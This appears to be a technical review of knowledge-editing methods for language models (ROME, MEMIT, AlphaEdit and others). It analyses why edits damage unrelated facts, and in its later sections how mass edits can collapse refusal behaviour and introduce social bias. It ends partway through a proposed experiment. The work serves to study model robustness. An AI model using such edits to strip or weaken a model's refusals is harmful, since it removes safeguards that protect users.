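| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
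| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

Each mask reversed over 80% of the training edits and, with one exception, at least 70% of the unseen ones. The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2 on ten relations absent from training. The raised attention contributions largely disappeared in both models. When the mask was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

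The paper takes this as proof that edits share a necessary mechanism, but the mask may oppose edits without removing anything they have in common. The mask sets entries to zero, which deletes both the original weight and the edit's change to it. In GPT-2 XL, the changes at the masked positions were about a tenth as large as the overall figure, so the mask removed only about 1% of the edit. It mostly deleted original weights, and it deletes the same ones for every edit.

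The MEMIT results support the same conclusion. The mask reversed most edits even though it covered only one of the edited layers and left the changes in the others in place. Deleting original weights also raised perplexity, which in Llama 3.2 was 9.46 before editing, 10.78 after MEMIT and 12.53 with the mask.

A fixed change that weakens any strong new signal from the edited layer could explain the reversals, the reduced attention contributions and the failure of new edits. Restoring the masked entries to their original values, instead of setting them to zero, would test this. If the edits then remained, the mask would work mainly by removing original weights.

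### Was the old fact overwritten?

However the mask works, its results show that the edited model still holds enough information to produce many of the old answers. The mask can't have memorized the answers for subjects that weren't in its training data. A general preference for true-sounding objects might reverse some edits, but it is unlikely to restore the unedited model's top answer in 60% to 78% of cases.

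This is less surprising than it sounds, because ROME only adds an update to W. The original matrix remains part of the sum. The edit replaces the result of one lookup, but other layers may hold information about the same fact. In that sense, the edit overwrites one lookup and suppresses the fact in the rest of the model.

The survival of the old fact doesn't prove that attention suppresses it, because subtracting the update would restore the old answer however the edit worked. *One Mask to Rule Them All* also uses suppression to explain why edits fail to carry over to related facts. That is plausible, but related facts about other subjects have different keys, so an edit would have a limited effect on them even if it had erased the original fact completely.

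An edit can also change a model's immediate answer but fail when the model reasons further. Ren and colleagues edited the DeepSeek model to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth. The model began with "Dagobert?" but then reasoned to Clovis I, a Frankish king. The true answer is Oedipus, so the model ended with neither the edited answer nor the correct one.

Captured attention begins only after the edited matrix has produced a strong output, so it follows the other mechanisms instead of replacing them. It fits errors about the edited subject especially well, because that subject's token carries the full residual. When a question doesn't mention the edited subject, the edit can capture attention only if some token in the prompt has an overlapping key.

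## Which mechanism explains which damage

So far, key overlap, disabling edits and weight growth have appeared as separate explanations, but each concerns a different factor of the same expression. After n edits to one layer, the value vector of another fact j has shifted by

Σ p(i,j)rᵢ, where p(i,j) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

Overlap between keys makes the numerator of p nonzero. In a disabling edit, the denominator, which the original ROME code computes with two different keys, becomes smaller. Weight growth lengthens the residual rᵢ.

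The factors multiply, so even a small overlap can do damage if the denominator is tiny or the residual very long.

### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose an edit has a residual of length 5, and another fact's answer changes once its value vector shifts by 1. The first row below describes a typical unrelated fact, and each later row changes one factor. The two denominators are close to the averages for normal and disabling edits in GPT-2 XL.

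| Case | Numerator | Denominator | p | Residual | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical unrelated fact | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Strongly overlapping key | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Disabling edit | 0.1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Residual ten times as long | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |

Strong overlap changes the answers only for facts whose keys overlap strongly with the edited fact's key. A disabling edit multiplies every fact's shift by 250, so it changes almost every answer at once. A longer residual also multiplies every shift, but in this case a single edit still moves the typical fact by only half the amount needed to change its answer.

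Longer residuals matter more in a sequence of edits. If the shifts have random directions, it takes about 400 ordinary edits to move the typical fact by 1, but only four edits with the longer residual. If the shifts all point the same way, it takes 20 ordinary edits or two with the longer residual.

The three causes should therefore leave different patterns. Overlap should harm some facts much more than others. A small denominator should let a single edit break a fresh model. With growing residuals, an edit that is harmless when made first should become destructive when made after many others. Gupta and colleagues saw this last pattern with MEMIT, where editing a fact broke GPT-J late in a run but did not when the same edit was made at the start.

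### Solving all the edits together

Batch editing keeps the overlap with existing facts but avoids applying edits to weights that earlier edits have changed. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues described earlier, Llama 3 8B Instruct could still give the new answers and judge the sentiment of film reviews after 10,000 edits in one batch, but it failed after about 2,000 sequential edits.

Each subject has much the same key under either schedule, so the edits overlap with existing facts about equally. This overlap is therefore not enough to cause collapse, at least up to 10,000 edits.

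It may not cause much damage. With a version of AlphaEdit that matches the batch solution, the correct object was the top answer for 20.8% of neighborhood prompts after 10,000 edits, compared with 21.6% for two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Qwen3 8B lost more under the equivalent version of MEMIT, falling from 11.3% after 1,000 edits to 8.8% after 10,000. It lost about a fifth of its correct answers but kept working.

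Batch editing also changes two other things. It computes every residual from the original weights, which prevents the feedback loop, and it allows for overlap among the edits themselves. To see why the second point matters, take two facts whose whitened keys have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5. One edit should raise the output by 1 in some direction, and the other should lower it by 1:

1. ROME makes the first edit, which also raises the output for the second key by 0.5.
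2. The second edit must then lower that output by 1.5, and half of this change reaches the first key.
3. The first fact ends up at 0.25 instead of 1, so it has lost three quarters of its edit.

Solving for both edits together stores each one in full, even though the joint update is larger, with a norm of 2 in whitened space compared with 1.3 for the two separate edits. This kind of damage is therefore unrelated to the size of the update.

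### Same overlap, different residuals

Liu and colleagues' update rules help separate residuals from overlap. Let Δₜ be the total change to the weights after t edits, and let Aₜ combine the original keys with the keys of every edit so far. A sequential method that protects earlier edits uses

Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + rₜkₜᵀAₜ⁻¹

while their rule for matching the batch solution uses

Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + (rₜ − Δₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹

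In the second rule, rₜ is the residual measured from the original weights, and the extra term subtracts what earlier edits have added to the output for this key. The two rules differ only in their residuals, which both multiply by the same kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹, so overlap affects them equally for a given set of keys.

MEMIT with protection for earlier edits failed at around 6,000 edits, while the batch-matching version kept working through all 10,000. This is good evidence that residuals as well as overlap determine whether a long sequence of edits ends in collapse.

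Liu and colleagues also measured ‖(Wₜ − W₀)K₀‖, the combined shift in the outputs for the original keys. This is the sum from the start of this section, taken over existing associations. In GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3, the shift stayed smallest with the batch-matching rule and kept growing with the other methods.

Protecting earlier edits helps even when nothing controls the residuals. Liu and colleagues gradually increased the weight that the update gives to earlier edits' keys, and the model became steadily more stable. Interference among edits and growing residuals therefore both reduce the number of edits a model can take before it breaks down, and batch editing removes both problems.

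Some of the loss in long sequences comes from rounding errors, which built up when Liu and colleagues updated the weights and the inverse matrix step by step in 32-bit arithmetic. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3 8B, the success rate was 81.2%, compared with 91.3% when they recomputed the same solution directly from the original weights.

Results from Anand also hint that the number of steps matters. Two AlphaEdit runs on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct are labeled "b50" and "b200", presumably for the number of facts per step. After 1,000 edits, MMLU accuracy had fallen from 62.75% to 22.75% in the first run and 57.5% in the second. But three other AlphaEdit runs, which differed from one another only in the order of the edits, scored 24.5%, 27.5% and 51.75%, so one pair of runs isn't enough to show that the number of steps caused the difference.

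### What remains when value vectors stop growing

Norm anchoring still makes edits one after another, but it holds the length of each new value vector fixed, which stops the feedback loop. If overlap causes damage of its own, some damage should remain, and on CounterFact some does. After Liu, Zhu and colleagues made all 20,877 edits to Llama 3 8B with anchored AlphaEdit, efficacy was 97.95, but locality had fallen from 89.79 to 60.44.

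A collapsed model scores about 50, so this loss is larger than it looks. The anchored model kept only about a quarter of its original margin above 50, though AlphaEdit without anchoring kept none. Most of the damage was cumulative, since average locality was still 86.6 when each anchored edit was made separately.

We can check whether the loss grew the way accumulated overlap should. Assume that the model's preference for the true object over the new one follows a normal distribution across neighborhood prompts, and that edits add random shifts to it. If each edit's shift is independent, the variance of the total grows in proportion to the number of edits. If edits keep pushing each prompt in the same direction, it grows with the square of that number. Fitting each version to the scores before editing and after 10,000 edits gives a prediction for 20,877 edits:

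| Model | Before editing | 10,000 edits | 20,877 edits, measured | Predicted, independent shifts | Predicted, steady shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.8 | 64.6 | 60.4 | 60 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.2 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 71 | 66 |
| GPT-J | 83.7 | 67.0 | 60.8 | 63 | 59 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.7 | 59.2 | 56.8 | 57 | 55 |

Independent shifts give the better prediction for three models, while GPT-J falls between the two predictions. The damage that remains under anchoring therefore looks like many small, mostly unrelated disturbances of stable size, which is what weak overlap would produce. But this is a rough calculation from three points per model, and other small independent errors would accumulate in the same way. Stronger evidence would be that the prompts with the highest p lost their answers first, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues didn't test.

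This result also seems to conflict with the very small loss of locality under batch-matching AlphaEdit. Half as many edits and a different update rule could explain some of the gap, but the measures also differ. Liu, Zhu and colleagues count a prompt as preserved if the model gives the true object a higher probability than the edit's new object. Liu and colleagues require the true object to be the model's top answer, which identifies facts the model knows well. If edits mainly reverse weak preferences, the first measure can fall sharply while the second hardly changes.

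### Why locality survives on zsRE

On zsRE, anchored AlphaEdit seemed to do no damage to unrelated facts in Llama 3 8B. Locality was 32.1 before editing and 32.2 after 19,086 edits. Overlap may explain this, because the usual zsRE test uses a random unrelated fact, while CounterFact tests subjects close to the edited one.

The other models don't fit this explanation so well:

| Model | zsRE locality before editing | After anchored AlphaEdit |
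|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.1 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 | 42.5 |
| GPT-J | 27.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 24.3 | 12.8 |

GPT-2 XL lost almost half its correct answers, so editing can damage random facts too. Qwen2.5's score rose, so editing must have done more than preserve old facts. Thousands of edits in question form may teach a model to give short answers, which could raise its score and hide the loss of some facts. Ma and colleagues found a larger rise with StableEdit, an editor that standardizes gradients. Llama 3 8B Instruct's locality score on zsRE rose from 38.9 to 48.2 after editing.

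It is also unclear how unrelated the test facts were. Liu, Zhu and colleagues print sample zsRE records whose locality prompts are about the edited subject. In one, the edit changes the publisher of the video game *Alien Front Online*, and the locality prompt is about the game's country of origin. If the subject's name comes first in both prompts, the two facts share a key and p is 1.

If the scores come from prompts like these, overlap should cause heavy damage, but Llama 3 shows none. Without damage, the new value vector would have to hold both the old fact and the new one, and MEMIT-Merge showed that a vector can hold many facts about one subject. The difference between the two datasets is therefore weak evidence for overlap, although the damage on CounterFact still needs an explanation.

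### Size against direction

Anand's comparison of MEMIT with random weight changes, described earlier, tests whether the size of a change alone explains its damage. It uses 174 facts about subjects that none of the edits mention. Anand ranked the model's choices between passage and memory by confidence and calculated the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. The error measure is the area under the curve of these rates, so it rises when the model makes more mistakes on its most confident choices.

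The paper's headline figure, a rise of 0.107, comes from a cautious form of fine-tuning with LoRA, not from a locate-and-edit method. MEMIT produced a rise of 0.102, compared with 0.005 for the random changes. Anand reports only one set of random changes alongside all the editors and doesn't state which editor's norm it matches, so we can't be sure that the changes in either comparison are exactly equal in size.

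This uncertainty doesn't matter much. Even the strongest random changes Anand tried, which raised perplexity to 26.0 compared with 11.5 under MEMIT, harmed the model's judgment less than MEMIT did, so the direction of MEMIT's changes clearly matters.

Whitening makes it more surprising that, in Anand's experiment, MEMIT disturbed ordinary text more than a random change of equal norm did. Per unit of norm, a random update changes ordinary outputs by about the square root of the average eigenvalue of C. A typical ROME update changes them by about the square root of the harmonic mean of the eigenvalues, which can't be larger. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the two values are 1.58 and 1.26. MEMIT's update for a single fact points in the same direction as ROME's, so the random change should have disturbed ordinary text at least as much.

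Several things could explain this:

- The test facts also come from CounterFact, so their keys may overlap with the edited keys more than ordinary keys do. But perplexity on ordinary text also rose more under MEMIT, which this can't explain.
- MEMIT's residuals point in directions that later layers turn into answers, while most random directions may have little effect on the output.
- The edits may reinforce one another along directions that ordinary text uses often.

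The last two explanations concern the direction of the residuals, which the length of rᵢ does not measure. Overlap determines how much of a residual reaches another fact, but the harm also depends on what later layers do with that part.

### The same subjects with different targets

In another control, Anand kept the edited subjects but trained each edit toward the new object of some other edit, and otherwise ran MEMIT as usual. After 1,000 of these edits, MMLU accuracy was 28.25%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 60.5% after the normal edits.

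Both versions use the same subjects, so the keys in the unedited model and the overlaps between them are also the same. Only the value vectors differ at the start. A mismatched object, such as a company in place of a language, probably needs a longer residual, though Anand doesn't report the lengths. The large difference in damage is hard to explain by overlap alone. After 100 edits the two versions scored 61.75% and 62.25%, so most of the difference developed later.

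This control also shows how much the choice of facts can matter. A method that seems safe for 1,000 edits with plausible objects might fail after far fewer edits with implausible ones.

### Damage that spans several layers

The sum of p times the residual describes a single matrix, but MEMIT changed five in this model. Anand saved the changes to each layer and applied them to the original model separately and in combination. Anand then measured how much the model's preference between its memory and a passage making a false claim varied from fact to fact. If that variation shrinks, the model distinguishes less between cases.

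| Changes applied | Remaining variation |
|---|---|
| All five layers | 62% |
| Any four layers | 79% to 85% |
| Any one layer | 97% to 103% |
| Random changes | 98% |

Changing one layer alone had almost no effect, but leaving any one layer unchanged recovered about half the loss. The changes must therefore amplify one another's effects, either because each layer receives inputs that earlier layers have altered or because the combined shift crosses some threshold. Adding up the damage predicted for each matrix separately would miss most of this loss.

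The harm isn't specific to locate-and-edit methods either. LoRA has no closed-form update and assigns no key to a subject, but it damaged the model's confidence about as much as MEMIT did. MEMIT made the model more likely to accept the passage, while the cautious LoRA edits made it rely more on memory. This kind of damage may come from repeatedly training a model on isolated facts, regardless of the formula used to change the weights.

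### Bounded, nearly perpendicular updates

StableEdit controls the length of updates and how they add up. Instead of searching for a value vector as ROME does, it takes one gradient, which gives the direction in which the matrix's output should change. It keeps a running estimate of the mean and covariance of these gradients. For each new edit, it subtracts the mean from the gradient, rescales the result so that all directions vary equally, and solves a least-squares problem with a penalty on the size of the update.

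Ma and colleagues split each gradient into a part that all edits share and a part specific to the fact. They prove three things about the resulting updates, under assumptions that include a gradient distribution that changes less and less over time:

- The shared part fades as the estimate of the mean improves.
- The expected size of the specific part stays below a fixed limit.
- Apart from a term that vanishes over time, the expected overlap between two updates depends on the alignment of their specific gradients, weighted by the overlap of their inputs.

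Subtracting the mean removes the component that does the most harm over a long sequence of edits, because shifts that point the same way add up fastest. Rescaling limits the length of each shift. Neither step reduces the overlap between keys, so individual edits still affect other facts, but these effects accumulate more slowly.

The updates are nearly perpendicular only if the gradients specific to each edit are unrelated. A long series of edits that all changed French speakers' mother tongue to English might not meet this condition. The argument is also partly circular, because gradients change slowly only if the updates are already under control. Ma and colleagues present this as a self-reinforcing loop, and their measurements are consistent with it, since the estimated mean and covariance changed quickly at first and then settled.

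In their experiments, the two properties appeared together. The cosine between consecutive updates stayed close to zero in GPT-J, and the size of the updates stayed bounded in Llama 3 8B Instruct, while AlphaEdit's updates kept growing. But removing the normalization doesn't show which property prevents collapse, because the method then barely edits at all. After 20,000 edits to Mistral 7B, the scores without normalization were almost identical to those of the unedited model:

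| Version | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 39.14 | 38.21 | 41.62 |
| StableEdit | 78.90 | 72.57 | 47.36 |
| StableEdit without normalization | 39.13 | 38.18 | 41.61 |

The model kept its original abilities but didn't learn the new facts, although Ma and colleagues describe this as a dramatic collapse. A more informative test would compare a version that only subtracts the mean with one that only rescales the gradients. If the first still worked after a long sequence of edits and the second failed, alignment between edits would be the more important cause.

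### Matching damage to causes

Three checks can help identify what broke a model. If the last edit also breaks a fresh copy, the likely cause is the denominator in ROME's update, and r-ROME should prevent the failure. If inserting the same facts in one batch leaves the model working, the damage came from editing sequentially, not from overlap with existing facts. If anchoring the value vectors also prevents the failure, growing residuals contributed to it, and any remaining loss of locality probably comes from overlap.

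The cause is clearest for wrong answers about related facts and for disabling edits. It is least certain for the gradual loss of general ability, which also depends on the direction of the residuals and on interactions between layers.

| Damage | Key overlap | Small denominator | Growing residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about related facts | Main cause, strongest when facts share a key | Changes almost all answers, related or not | Make each leak larger but aren't necessary |
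| Loss of earlier edits | Main cause, through overlap among the edits | Destroys earlier edits all at once | Speed up the loss |
| Gradual loss of general ability | Lets edits affect ordinary text, but does limited harm in a batch | Not a cause, because the damage is immediate | Probably a major cause in long sequences |
| Sudden collapse | Not sufficient in batches of up to 10,000 edits | Explains collapse after a single edit with the original ROME code | Best explanation for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, together with interference among edits |

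## What each mechanism implies about facts and values sharing storage

Editing a fact in a model can also change how it responds to harmful requests or describes social groups. This may be because the model stores facts and values together, but weight growth could have the same effect without shared storage. "Values" here means measurable dispositions to refuse harmful requests, treat social groups differently, and judge actions right or wrong. The term doesn't imply that a model wants anything.

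Facts and values could share storage in three senses. In the weakest sense, they depend on the same weight matrix. A matrix with tens of millions of entries can do many jobs, so an edit to a fact needn't affect a value that uses the same matrix. In a stronger sense, their keys also overlap, so an edit to a fact adds a share p of its residual to the output for a value-laden prompt. In the third sense, they use different matrices but depend on the same later layers, so an edit that distorts the input to those layers can harm both.

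### Refusals after thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original AlphaEdit experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and extended them to 10,000 sequential edits. They tested refusals with XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3 8B. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and a perfect score is 1. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and SST tests how well the model judges sentiment in film reviews.

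| Edits | XSTest | BoolQ | MMLU | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 5,000 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 6,000 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

Between 5,000 and 6,000 edits, the model lost its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, along with much of its reading comprehension. Its safety score of 0.33 is what a model would get by responding to every request the same way, if the test has equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests and averages F1 over the two kinds. The same score recurs on several other two-choice tasks, which suggests that the model was giving the same response every time. The score doesn't show whether it refused every request or none.

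The earlier decline looks more selective, because XSTest fell by 0.14 over the first 3,000 edits while MMLU hardly changed. But XSTest was back at 0.84 after 5,000 edits, when the other scores were still falling, so the dip may be noise. The scores have no error bars, and Suresh and Hariharan didn't compare the edits with random changes of the same size.

Suresh and Hariharan's results at 5,000 edits are also hard to reconcile. On CounterFact, Llama 3 8B scored about 49 each for efficacy, generalization and locality, as a collapsed model would, yet its XSTest score was as high as before editing. GPT-J's efficacy was 48 after 5,000 edits and 98 after 10,000. They leave open whether that recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation.

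The other three models, GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B, had almost no ability to refuse before any edits, with scores between 0.39 and 0.42, so their stable scores afterward are not evidence that refusals are robust.

The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that AlphaEdit and other recent methods have largely reduced side effects. That fits what happens to Llama 3 8B's general abilities over the first 3,000 edits, but not after later ones.

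An older study, *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found safety problems after far fewer edits. Li and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B with methods including ROME and MEMIT, then tested it on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, where the model classifies statements as toxic or not. With most methods, scores fell after a few dozen edits. Many rose again at 100 edits, which Li and colleagues attribute to severe disruption of the model's knowledge. Such disruption can raise scores on a test with a few fixed answers because guessing can do better than consistently choosing the wrong answer.

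Neither test measures refusals directly, since a model can recognize a toxic statement and still write one. Li and colleagues also found that editing reduced general abilities, such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, about equally. This suggests broad damage, and the lower safety scores may be part of it.

### Bias and moral judgment

The evidence on social bias is more detailed. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of 3,516 edits to people's gender, citizenship, birthplace, native language or field of work. It applies MEMIT to five models and also tests fine-tuning and MEND on GPT-J.

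One test covered other people for whom the edit's new object was already correct. For example, after an edit changed someone's native language from Dutch to English, the test measured the model's confidence that Barack Obama's is English. MEMIT made Mistral 7B Instruct less confident of the right answer in about a third of the combinations of racial group and property, and in about a quarter of the combinations of geographic origin and property. Across the five models, the most affected racial groups were Black, East Asian and Jewish people.

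If Obama's key overlaps positively with the edited one, simple overlap predicts that the edit will push his answer toward English, which is already correct. The losses must therefore come from negative overlaps or some other kind of damage. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts are a harsher test because positive overlap pushes their answers away from the truth.

Another test measured accuracy on a different property of the edited person. When MEMIT changed someone's gender in GPT-J, accuracy on that person's field of work fell from 24% to 7%. Changing the birthplace reduced it from 22% to 12%. Halevy and colleagues interpret such losses as a sign that the model's representations of gender and work are entangled.

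The shared key is a simpler explanation for much of this, since the prompts for both properties start with the person's name. Gender edits may do more harm because GPT-J identified everyone's gender correctly before editing, and reversing such a firm answer probably takes a larger residual.

Halevy and colleagues also asked three annotators to compare 252 pairs of texts that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. A positive score means that a flaw was more common after the edit:

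| Edited property | Sexism | Xenophobia | Racism | Injected religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.509 | −0.009 | −0.014 | −0.005 |
| Citizenship | 0.004 | 0.172 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Field of work | 0.027 | −0.008 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

This pattern is selective. Gender edits increased sexism and no other flaw in the table, while citizenship edits increased the other three. General damage to the model would probably not have matched the flaws to the edited properties so closely. After an edit to the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow's gender, the model described him as "a female cat".

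But each text describes the person whose gender or citizenship the edit changed. Most gender edits changed men to women, and most citizenship edits changed Europeans to citizens of countries in Asia, the Middle East or Africa. The model may have applied biases it already had to someone it now placed in a different group. To find out whether the edits changed the biases, researchers would need to take women and people from those regions whom no edit mentioned, and compare texts about them from before and after the edits.

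In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) wrote more than 1,200 direct edits to moral judgments, with an action in place of the subject. One changes the completion of "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates" from "accountability" to "self-incrimination". They applied ROME to GPT-2 XL, with the key at the last token of the action, as for a person's name.

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan et al., 2025) used ROME, fine-tuning, prompt instructions and other methods to edit models' judgments and behavior in particular moral scenarios. These edits could also raise or lower moral accuracy across other scenarios. This shows that changes can spread from one value to another, but not that editing a fact, such as someone's birthplace, would affect a model's values.

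### Where refusal sits

Facts and refusals can share storage, even in the weakest sense, only if refusals depend on some of the matrices that editing methods change. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested where refusals are stored by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used two pairs of models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama 3.1, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

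The largest test used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained Qwen model refused and its counterpart answered. Copying all the MLP weights restored 61 refusals, compared with 8 for all the attention weights. It also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2. In smaller tests on the Llama pair, MLP weights again restored more refusals than attention weights. On one set of 30 harmful requests, MLP weights restored 21 refusals and attention weights restored 5.

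MLPs also contain most of the weights. In the Qwen models, they have about seven times as many weights as the attention blocks, which is close to the ratio of 61 to 8. So the result shows that much of the refusal behavior depends on MLPs, but it doesn't show that an individual MLP weight matters more than an individual attention weight.

Zong and colleagues then copied the MLPs in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that restored the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. They present this as evidence that refusals are concentrated in the middle of the network, but some of the choices were very close. In one search on the Llama pair, no single block restored any refusals, so the choice depended on a tiebreaker that counted other safe answers. In another, several blocks tied on refusals.

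Even in the 100-request test, layers 8 to 11 alone restored only 13 refusals, just ahead of layers 20 to 23, which restored 11. Two blocks of layers together restored 29 refusals and six restored 64, but adding the last block reduced the number to 61. Refusal behavior therefore seems to be spread across many interdependent MLPs, with somewhat more of it in layers 8 to 11.

Locate-and-edit methods change some of the same layers that Zong and colleagues copied. MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B, and layer 8, which is in both ranges, was often the most effective single layer in the Qwen pair. This overlap makes it plausible that facts and values share a matrix. But Zong and colleagues copied all three matrices in each MLP, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit change only the last one.

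### Can a subject's key reach a refusal?

An editor reads the key at the last token of a subject's name, whereas a refusal may depend on activations at the end of a conversation prompt. Chat models put the user's request inside a template, which adds tokens after the request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that internal states at the request's last token clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the template's last token clustered by whether the model would refuse.

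Zhao and colleagues also changed the models' internal states directly. Shifting these states toward harmfulness made models treat harmless requests as harmful. Models refused when the states were shifted toward refusal, but their answers about whether the request could cause harm generally didn't change. An edit could therefore reduce refusals by making a model less likely to recognize harm or less likely to refuse requests it recognizes as harmful.

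The difference in position doesn't protect refusals, because the edited matrix processes every token. If the key at a template token overlaps with Darrieux's key, an edit about her changes the output there too. An edit can affect refusals more directly when a request names the edited subject. For example, a fact about a poison and a request to misuse it could both depend on the key for the poison's name. Later attention blocks would then carry the altered output to the end of the prompt.

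Random overlap is too weak to matter much. By the 1/√d estimate, p between random keys in Llama 3 8B is typically about 1/120. If the signs are random and the residuals have constant length, 3,000 edits to one layer would shift another output by about 0.46 times the length of one residual. The output has 4,096 dimensions, so about 1/64 of that shift, or less than 1% of the length of one residual, would lie along any particular direction, such as the one for refusal. A noticeable change in refusals would need systematic overlap, residuals that tend to point toward or away from the refusal direction, or much longer residuals.

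The keys for chat-template tokens might overlap more than this. The Wikipedia text used to estimate C doesn't contain chat templates, so whitening could stretch these keys and make p larger. ROME's formula has no term that specifically protects them.

Even then, the edit might not harm the model's ability to tell requests apart. For harmful request a and harmless request b, the difference between their outputs at the last template token changes by

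Σ (p(i,a) − p(i,b)) × rᵢ

If the template dominates the keys for both harmful and harmless requests, the edits overlap nearly equally with both keys. The two outputs then move together and the difference between them hardly changes, so the model might refuse more requests of every kind, or fewer. The edits can make the model confuse harmful requests with harmless ones through this matrix only if they overlap differently with the two keys.

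It is easier to show that facts and values depend on the same later layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a refusal direction at 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the way through the model by subtracting the average internal state for 450 harmless prompts from the average for 450 harmful ones. In a 32-layer model like Llama 3 8B, the earliest point would be around layer 12, after all the layers that MEMIT edits. Any distortion that MEMIT causes can therefore reach the layers that represent refusal.

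### What each account predicts

If key overlap causes the disturbance, edits should change values selectively. Edits to people's nationalities should affect descriptions of other people with similar keys more than they affect refusals. The residual determines the direction of the change. An edit that makes Darrieux's mother tongue English produces a residual that promotes "English", so if the edit leaks into a harmful request, it should mainly make "English" slightly more likely. The model would become more compliant only if the residual also opposed refusal, or if later layers responded to it by reducing refusal.

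Overlap therefore seems more relevant to social bias than to refusals, since descriptions of people depend on names and nationalities, which are also common subjects of edits. Moral judgments may fall between the two. The key for "confessing to a mistake" probably has little in common with the key for Darrieux, but it might overlap with keys for facts about trials or confessions.

Norm growth should cause broad damage even if facts and values are stored in entirely separate matrices. Once the edited layers' output is much larger than the rest of the model's, every distinction computed elsewhere has less effect, including the one between safe and harmful requests. XSTest and BoolQ scores collapsed together, which fits this prediction, although Suresh and Hariharan didn't measure the norm.

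Broad damage can still look selective. If the model refuses some requests by a narrow margin and answers arithmetic questions with high confidence, weakening everything equally will change the refusals first. Researchers therefore need to compare prompts on which the model was equally confident before the edits.

A disabling edit provides no evidence about where values are, because it would destroy refusals wherever the model stored them.

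### Why damage doesn't prove shared storage

Even a precise change doesn't show that an edit reached the place where the model stores something. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested this for facts. They used causal tracing to estimate where GPT-J stores 652 facts, then edited each fact with ROME at different layers. If editing worked by rewriting the stored fact, it should have succeeded most often in the layers where tracing found that fact.

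Tracing where a fact is stored did not help predict how well ROME could edit it at a given layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. ROME's average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, although many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers it usually edits.

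When edits succeed nearly 100% of the time, there is little variation for tracing to explain, so a weak correlation at layer 6 isn't surprising by itself. But Hase and colleagues also tried other methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance.

Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information stored in another. The same could happen to values. Suppose layer 5 stores a fact and layer 20 makes the model refuse. An edit to layer 5 could add a vector that cancels the refusal signal or changes layer 20's input so that it no longer triggers a refusal. The model would then stop refusing, even though the weights in layer 20 had not changed.

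Changing a model's moral judgment with an edit doesn't necessarily show where the model stores that judgment. ROME might change what a model writes about confessing to a mistake without changing the weights that store its original judgment. Zong and colleagues' method gives better evidence of location because it copies weights that safety training has changed. But if the copied weights restore refusals, that shows only that they are sufficient, and other weights might restore refusals too.

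The absence of damage is equally ambiguous. If a model's refusals are intact after 1,000 edits, their keys may not overlap with the edited keys, or they may overlap but the refusals have enough margin that the edits' side effects don't change them.

### A deciding experiment

A better test would predict which values an edit will change before making it. It needs a chat model that refuses reliably, along with harmful requests, harmless requests that sound similar, descriptions of unedited people, and moral judgments. Ordinary factual questions would provide a comparison. The experiment could proceed as follows:

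1. Record the keys at every token of these prompts, including the template tokens, in each layer that the editor will change.
2. Compute p between those keys and the keys of many possible edits. Choose one group of edits that overlaps strongly with the value-laden prompts and another that overlaps weakly. Match the groups on relation and residual length.
3. Predict how far each prompt's output will shift by adding up p times the residual. For refusals, use the part of the shift that lies along the refusal direction.
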